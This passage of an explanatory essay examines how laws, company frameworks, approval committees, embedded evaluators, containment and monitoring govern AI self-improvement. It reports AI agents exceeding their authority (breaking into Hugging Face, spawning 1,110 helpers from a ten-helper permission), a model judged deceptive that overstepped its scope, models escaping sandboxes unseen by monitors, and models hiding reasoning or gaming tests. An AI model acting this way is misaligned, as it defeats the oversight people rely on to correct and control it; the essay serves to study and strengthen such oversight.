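The same essay proposes halting when models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. A major advantage of this threshold is that two evaluators might get the same result. However, the test would measure what a model can do on well-defined tasks, not how a company is using it. One company might give such a model to customers but keep its own research in human hands, while another might hand its whole research programme to a weaker model.

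A different measure would be how much of the work people still understand. Approvers could lose track of it whether research moves at twice the old pace or one and a half times. Anthropic seems to recognise the danger. Zinner reports that the company's November filing included a warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes". Its logging plan is meant to help, but the committee would not learn much from logs that only another AI can read. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for when reviewers can no longer follow the research.

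### What the law adds

California and the European Union have binding rules that cover both pathways, though neither sets its own threshold for self-improvement. A bill in the US Congress and a statement by scientists go further but have no legal force.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Assess loss of control, including through self-improvement, and don't proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Both |
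| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, manage the risks of internal use, report serious incidents | Both |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill introduced in September 2026 | Outlaw superintelligence and its precursors | Mainly sanctioned |
| Beijing statement, International Dialogues on AI Safety | Non-binding, March 2024 | No self-copying or self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Mainly unsanctioned |

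The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done. Signatories must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The code lists ways this could happen, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception, and AI systems that autonomously create or improve other AI models. The last of these happens in both the approved programme and the frozen model.

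A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go on developing or using a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. This rule can halt sanctioned growth, but the developer sets the level and does the assessment. Unlike under a purely voluntary framework, the Commission's AI Office sees the documents and can object. The code also requires quick reports of serious incidents, including unsanctioned behaviour such as a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. Coverage is weaker for models that never leave the company. The code asks for risk assessment throughout a model's life, but the Act's duties apply to models that developers put on the European market.

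SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with internal use more directly. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of these risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

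Under the law, catastrophic risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents that developers must report within 15 days include any loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it seems to be reportable only under the deception rule.

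SB 53 does much less about approval. The law takes the company's own thresholds as given, so a company whose committee misjudged six generations of models in a row would comply as long as it had published its method of judging and followed it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules, which may explain this. The companies keep some of the legal material in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and Anthropic also uses other documents for legal duties that differ from its policy.

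Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Companies would no longer decide whether to build such systems, so a company's approval would not be a defence. The main objection, reflected in the article's title, is that the list of traits is too broad. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would need a legal definition of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own definition even though it can see all its own data.

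The Beijing statement came from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, and its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The most relevant of its proposed red lines is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. It would forbid everything the frozen model did and, on a strict reading, some of what OpenAI's agents did if they started other agents without permission.

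The statement requires human assistance as well as approval. A committee signed off each generation of the approved programme, but by the sixth generation the people at that company do hardly any of the work. If "assistance" means a real contribution, the red line prohibits a fully automated programme even when every generation has been approved, though the scientists may have meant less by the word. A separate red line prohibits AI that can consistently mislead its designers about its capability to cross the other lines. This applies to both pathways, since hiding its abilities can help an AI win approval as well as conceal an escape.

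### Who writes the thresholds

Critics of company frameworks usually complain that the company writes the rules, decides whether it has kept them and can change them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the new policy as a promise to make a good argument, with Anthropic deciding what counts as one. He concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about testing, noting that in OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had evaluated.

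The policy's history partly supports the complaint. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans, goals and the two conditional promises about rivals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its lower research threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the policy because it was about to cross the threshold, but a safety framework should give people no reason to suspect this.

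Anthropic's main defence is that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it can promise from what it thinks every developer should do. It also describes the policy as a living document, and some of its early rules were poor. For instance, testing every three months pushed staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, so Anthropic changed the interval to six months.

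The second part of this defence is stronger, because nobody in 2023 knew how to define automated research, and a company that had kept its first definition would be following a worse rule today. Revisions have also tightened some requirements and loosened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an external review. In July it went from requiring that nearly all staff see the complete risk report to requiring that at least 200 do.

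The argument about rivals is harder to accept for this danger. It works best when competitors would impose the risk anyway, such as by helping people build weapons. A company that loses control of its own model adds another catastrophe, and the chance that a rival would have done the same a few months later does not make the world much safer. Every company can also use the same excuse. OpenAI's exit clause and Anthropic's conditional promises each depend on what the other company does, so both could follow their frameworks without either one stopping.

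Both can do more than their rules require. Anthropic, for example, delayed its latest model by six weeks in November (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outside review has also shown some independence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the policy under which such criticism is made public, but METR's finding did not oblige the company to do anything.

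Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists loss of control and automated research as separate risks and argues that laws requiring only transparency are no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation. For now, a large developer in California may raise its own threshold if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

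## How internal governance decides whether growth continues

A safety framework or a law can make a company pause before it trains the next model, but people at the company still have to assess the evidence and decide whether to continue. In the approved programme, the committee decided three times to continue after the model had acquired its unintended aim.

### How a company decides to continue

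Suppose the committee is meeting about the third generation. It needs to know what the model can do, whether it misbehaves when given the chance, what went wrong in training and whether the company's safeguards would hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides such evidence for a real model. Benchmarks and expert testers found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI classed it as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. To check Astra's behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking exercise behind the July breach and gave the model an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Astra did not try this in any of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried it in 56% of them.

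A score of zero on this test is a good result, but someone in the room should ask how else a model could get it. A reward-seeking model that recognised the test would also score zero. The presenter may not want to raise this, because the people who know a model best often built it. OpenAI has an internal safety group make a recommendation and Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer's signature, so both companies give somebody the job of asking awkward questions, though these people still work for the company.

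Objecting is easier when the default is to stop. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without anyone having to win an argument first. In the approved programme, the committee's default is to continue. The work is already under way, and anyone who wants to stop it has to persuade the others.

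The committee should also decide what would change its mind, preferably before it votes. It might agree to halt if the model hides a mistake in a report, or if an outside reviewer rejects the safety case. Once the company has spent the money and promised customers a product, each new warning will look like a small reason to abandon a large investment. The committee also has a deadline, because at some point the successor will be able to resist a reversal.

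### Why a refusal works better on the sanctioned pathway

Internal governance is the main safeguard against sanctioned growth because such growth can't happen without its approval. If the committee refuses to train a fourth generation, there is no fourth generation, even if the third has fooled every test. The committee doesn't need to know what is wrong with the model, only that the evidence isn't good enough. (The price is that it will sometimes hold back a model that was fine.)

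The committee receives no requests from the frozen model, so the company's decisions affect it only indirectly. Leaders decide which machines and passwords its agents can use and how many people watch those agents. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

Governance also includes incident response. An engineer who sees something odd on a Saturday needs to know whom to call and whether she may shut the system down herself. Before the July breach, one OpenAI team had seen warning signs, but the people handling the next alarm never learned why they mattered. Better software alone wouldn't have fixed that. Prompt disclosure also helps, because outsiders who know whose agents are attacking them can tell that developer to stop the runs.

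These measures make a held system less likely to escape, or limit the damage if it does. They depend on staff and technical limits working every day, whereas refusing to train a successor only has to work once per generation.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

After the July breach, OpenAI restricted approved work because its agents had acted without approval. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. These measures and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release sharply reduced the computing power going into such training. Some Astra-class experiments continued, but until 6 August most of their computing power went to testing the new safety and security measures.

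The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI trained at a smaller scale and gathered more evidence of alignment. The run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged whether it had met them.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further and moved it to more secure research environments. It did so without waiting for conclusive evidence of critical hacking abilities, as a careful committee should. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

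Astra-class computing power then fell by 59.2% in a week, but a 17.2% rise for other model classes offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total computing power fell by a little over 2%. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2 and the other models gained about 50.3. That gain was 17.2% of what the other models already had, so they started with about 293 units, and the total fell from about 393 units to 384.

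So the restriction affected Astra greatly but hardly reduced the amount of training OpenAI was doing. That may be acceptable if the danger comes from one unusually capable model. It is less reassuring if a pause is meant to give alignment research time to catch up, because researchers can develop a training method on a weaker model and use it on Astra later. In the earlier growth equation, with λ at 0.5, a 2.3% cut in computing power slows research by only about 1%. The real slowdown was probably greater, since researchers learn less about the strongest models from experiments on weaker ones.

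The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls the figures a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves in a company that wanted it to work. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the August restriction was meant to put Astra somewhere safer, not to slow the whole company. The figures also cover a single week and only some of OpenAI's computing power. But they are a warning to anyone designing a pause, because a pause that covers only a named model leaves the company free to use its chips for something else. A committee that wants to slow capability growth has to limit the computing power too, or reserve it for safety work.

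### The model OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

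Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, after working especially hard to keep it within its authorised scope. The next version was worse at staying within scope. A committee therefore can't treat one generation's good result as evidence about the next, even when the same company trains both and knows what to look for.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a developer will reject a valuable model because of its alignment. It is weaker evidence that the committee in the approved programme would have been saved, because Astra failed its tests and the third generation passed its own. Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally or training a successor from it, and those uses matter more for sanctioned growth than release does. Jain did say that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside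 the company as well as after release.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for this decision. Jackson has a point, because OpenAI cancelled the launch without needing anyone outside the company to agree, and it could have gone ahead the same way.

### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because by then a misaligned model might already have started a rogue deployment inside the company or tampered with its successor. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident also arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

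In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and let it use their models for free.

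OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The arrangement also has rules for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The committee in the approved programme got a similar question wrong. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can distinguish a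 clean result from one where the assessors couldn't look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will check on site how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward-hacking.

Many safety researchers say OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and approves of the assessors, but notes that on 12 September Altman had pledged employee-level access. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's separate commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence.

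The critics are right that a fixed scope and a short visit leave a lot uncovered, especially in a self-improvement programme that might run for years. Still, the company can't silence an embedded assessor's objections by changing a reporting line. But the assessors at both companies have no vote, so they can tell the public that a decision was bad but can't stop the company from making it.

### Why a careful company might go ahead anyway

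A committee may doubt its model and still approve the successor because it expects a rival to build one. Consider two equally advanced companies, A and B, with invented payoffs. If both wait or both proceed, each earns 5 units. If only one proceeds, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each company that proceeds also adds a small risk of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100 units. The table shows company A's expected payoff.

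| A's choice | B's choice | Each adds a 2% risk | Each adds a 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Proceed | Wait | 6 | 4 |
| Wait | Proceed | 0 | −2 |
| Proceed | Proceed | 1 | −3 |

(If both proceed, the calculation simply adds the two risks.)

At a 2% risk, A does better by proceeding, no matter what B does. The same is true for B, so both proceed and end up with 1 unit each, though they would have had 5 each if both had waited. The decision changes at 3%, so at 4% each does better by waiting, no matter what the other does.

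Now suppose the risk is actually 4%, but both committees believe it is 2%. Each will proceed and think that competition forced it to, even though an accurate estimate would have given both a selfish reason to wait. Better evidence about alignment can therefore reduce the pressure to race as well as improve a single company's decision.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a more realistic game, in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop. When the risk is high, restraint is stable and constant racing isn't. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing can remain stable even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop their models, so faster safety research may not be enough by itself.

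An agreement between rivals wouldn't remove every reason to hurry, either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into a preference for earlier rewards, harm that falls on others, and the advantage of beating a competitor. A monopolist would still have the first two. The paper also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh showing that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

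In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. But *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which the company that finishes behind never faces the risk it has built up. A real loss of control could hurt the losers as badly as the winner, so these games leave out one of the better reasons for restraint.

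Amodei thinks there is also a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. If waiting earned a company 2 units of goodwill in the table, it would do better to wait whatever its rival did, even at a 2% risk. The embedded assessors offer some support for Amodei's view, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, though OpenAI delivered a weaker version.

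### Waiting periods and conditional pauses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability growth so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also limit the speed of self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. Under the limit on self-improvement, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

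Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by six weeks. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January.

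A fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. If a generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait more than doubles the cycle, to 24 days. A company that always waits 14 days can complete at most 26 generations a year, however fast its AI researchers become, and one that waits 90 days can complete about four. Since runaway growth requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, a fixed wait should prevent it.

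However, the previous model can keep working on the successor while the new one is on hold, much as OpenAI's researchers moved to other models in August. A developer might also divide a big improvement into several small ones, none of which counts as "much stronger". The committee also has to use its two weeks well, since that is enough time to run many tests but not to learn how a model behaves after months of independent work.

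In June, Anthropic made a broader but conditional offer when it said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. They would also have to detect cheating, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic says it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who leads.

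Under a verified agreement, the companies in the table could only both wait or both proceed, so at a 2% risk they would choose 5 units over 1. Anthropic's offer is therefore sensible, but the company gives up nothing until somebody builds the means of verification. Pachocki is more urgent, believing that no developer can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards.

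David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, sees such proposals as a way for large developers to hold back their competitors. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks had previously accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", which the company denies. In December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that he also called the November plan regulatory capture.

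The timing has also made people suspicious. Scientific American notes that the June offer came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. When Amodei published his November essay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much.

Sacks's objection has some force against audits and embedded evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It has less force against the waiting period, because that would bind the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A law could exempt small developers from the other requirements.

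Some former employees say the companies are not cautious enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Resignations can attract public attention, but they also leave fewer people inside the companies to object to the next approval.

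Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, research would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

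They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. If a year or two is enough, repeated delays of a few weeks or months could make a real difference. If it takes a decade, no company can wait that long on its own and stay at the frontier, however good its committee is.

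## What monitoring and containment do on each pathway

A company that can't wait a decade to learn how to align its systems will have to run systems it doesn't fully trust. Containment limits what such a system can reach, and monitoring shows people what it is doing. The company with the frozen model needed both to work every day. The committee in the approved programme could have lost control even with excellent containment and monitoring, because it could lift any limit and ignore any warning.

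### What containment can hold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes "blocking interventions" from after-the-fact monitoring. Blocking interventions include sandboxes, protection of model weights, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that stop an action automatically. When they work, they protect the company even if nobody suspects the system.

Limits can act at each of the four stages of an escape. Sandboxes hinder overreach, expiring passwords hinder persistence, quotas on chips and spending hinder acquisition, and protected weights hinder growth. The chance of escape is the product of the chances of passing each stage, so a limit that never failed at any one stage would reduce it to zero.

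In practice, limits fail partly because they depend on what people know. A sandbox depends on staff knowing every connection it has to the outside, and a password depends on its issuer knowing how much access the task needed. A quota depends on somebody counting all the machines, including the spare ones on which the frozen model trained its successor.

Containment also depends on people wanting to contain the system. It did little to limit the approved programme, because the programme's committee gave each generation the chips, code and data it needed to build the next.

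OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in sandboxes during research, then shifting the emphasis to alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model in their own work. This shift is hard to avoid, because a model can't help much with research if it can't access what researchers use. Each approval therefore makes the company rely more on detecting problems and less on preventing them.

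AISI's July incident involved a similar choice. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes containment failure, where an agent defeats its limits, from authority failure, where it uses access it already has for something nobody intended. AISI's sandbox held, but AISI had given the agents internet access because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This decision was about access rather than capability growth, but a committee can make the same mistake about training if it relies on a judgement that was right two model generations ago.

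AISI now expects staff to justify internet access each time, and no longer grants it by default. A company could treat computing power the same way, so that a model's allowance expired unless someone justified renewing it.

Bhushan's main remedy is that authority should only narrow as one agent passes it to another. This would help with the agent that had permission to start ten helpers and ended up with 1,110. If the permission covered ten helpers in total, the first agent would have none left to pass on after starting them. The system would still need a reliable way to trace each helper back to the person who authorised the work.

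Limits also need monitoring, because staff can't repair a limit if they don't know it has failed. Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities.

### Fast enough to interrupt

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can use its actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor that detects something worrying can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

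Monitoring works against unsanctioned growth only if people notice the growth and stop the system while they still can. The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long each step takes.

| Incident | From the first unsanctioned act to discovery | From discovery to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 68 days from the first message, 8 from the start of the attack | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day |
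| AISI's tests | About 3 days | About an hour |
| Anthropic's January break-in | About 7 months | The run had already ended |

OpenAI took far longer to notice what its agents were doing than to stop them, partly because its staff didn't recognise the significance of what they saw in May. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* says OpenAI did not detect the breach for days. That is correct for the attack, but a company would want to measure the delay from the first message, when its agents hadn't yet harmed anyone.

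AISI was quicker, though it had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Some monitoring can't interrupt an agent's run. In March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's monitor reviewed its coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. That is a reasonable way to learn what agents tend to do, but it would be too late to stop a run like those in Anthropic's four break-ins, which lasted 10 to 34 hours.

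OpenAI has since moved towards faster alarms. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if the monitor had been running in July. A day would be ample under OpenAI's newer rule that staff pause an activity if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done, so the estimate is better evidence that the monitor would catch a repeat of the incident than that it would catch something new.

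In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers of automated checks and a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, and this distinction is a good guide to which actions need an instant alarm. A reviewer can correct an agent's exaggerated result a week later, but if an agent copies its weights to a machine outside the company, finding out a week later doesn't bring them back. A company with limited staff should therefore put its blocks and fastest monitors on the actions it can't undo.

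### Evidence that changes a decision

On the sanctioned pathway, monitoring and containment may have no unauthorized activity to stop, because the company has approved the training run and wants it to finish. Monitoring helps only if it gives the company a reason to change its decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company in the original worked example installs a monitor that detects warning signs in 60% of the misaligned systems it would otherwise approve, and in 60% of escapes. The committee acts on half of the monitor's warnings, and security staff stop half of the escapes it detects. The chance of misjudgement then falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the chance of escape from 0.2 to 0.14, and the total risk from 0.030 to about 0.022.

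If the committee still listens to warnings but the security staff are always too late, the total risk is 0.024. If the staff are fast enough but the committee ignores every warning, it is 0.0285. The monitor removes four times as much risk in the first case as in the second, because most of the risk in this example comes from bad approvals. The ratio would be different for a company with careful assessors and poor limits.

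OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would then have to explain any unresolved warning before the run could continue. OpenAI regards a full safety case as an aspiration for now. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power.

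Monitoring can also supply evidence that tests can't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. People who monitor a model's ordinary work don't have to stage a situation that it might recognise as a test. But a misaligned model that is waiting for a better opportunity will also do its ordinary work well, so monitoring that work may not expose it.

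How much people can learn therefore depends on what they watch.

| What people watch | Against unsanctioned growth | Against sanctioned growth |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Often enough, since an unapproved training run is itself the breach | Weak if the system behaves well until it can succeed |
| Written reasoning | Can show a plan before the system acts on it | Can show why the system is behaving well |
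| Internal activity | Can raise an alarm about a plan the model never writes down | Can suggest aims the model never writes down |

The committee in the approved programme needed evidence about the AI's aims. Such evidence is harder to get than a record of the AI's actions, and at least one form of it, the AI's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Modern models work through hard problems in a written chain of thought before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called these chains of thought a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring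 actions and outputs alone.

Pachocki argues that a model's reasoning should be informative because OpenAI trains the model on its results and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad idea there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from customers, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look presentable.

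If a company trains a model until the alarms stop, the model may have learned only to avoid triggering them, so their absence is weak evidence that the model is safe. A warning is more useful as a reason to pause and investigate than as a training target.

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

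- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the text it trains on and the text it leaves alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

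AISI has measured the second and third of these. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it concludes from tests on unreleased models that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that AISI tested had got past problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content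 out without being told to. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, presented models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring.

A third AISI experiment shows how monitoring can fail if people can no longer rely on the reasoning. Testers told models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was an unreleased version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

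Being able to do forty minutes of mathematics without writing it down is also far short of being able to plan a project that takes weeks that way. Training a successor in secret would involve a lot of code, many experiments and repeated corrections, and a model would probably still have to write much of that down. METR's judgement in early 2026 that the best models had to reason in ordinary language on hard problems now has less support, but it still has some.

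Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable. This makes the claim of better alignment harder for a committee to assess, because the evidence for it comes partly from methods that work less well on Astra.

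Pachocki doesn't think the problem is insurmountable, and he wants to monitor models by combining their written reasoning with signals from inside the network. He expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", but this would slow sanctioned growth only if developers treated low confidence as a reason to wait. A company can still train a bigger model when its current one is hard to monitor.

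### Reading internal activity

A language model computes with numbers called activations, whether or not it writes anything. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. A probe is a simple monitor trained to recognise patterns of activations that tend to accompany something people care about, such as deception. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system uses probes.

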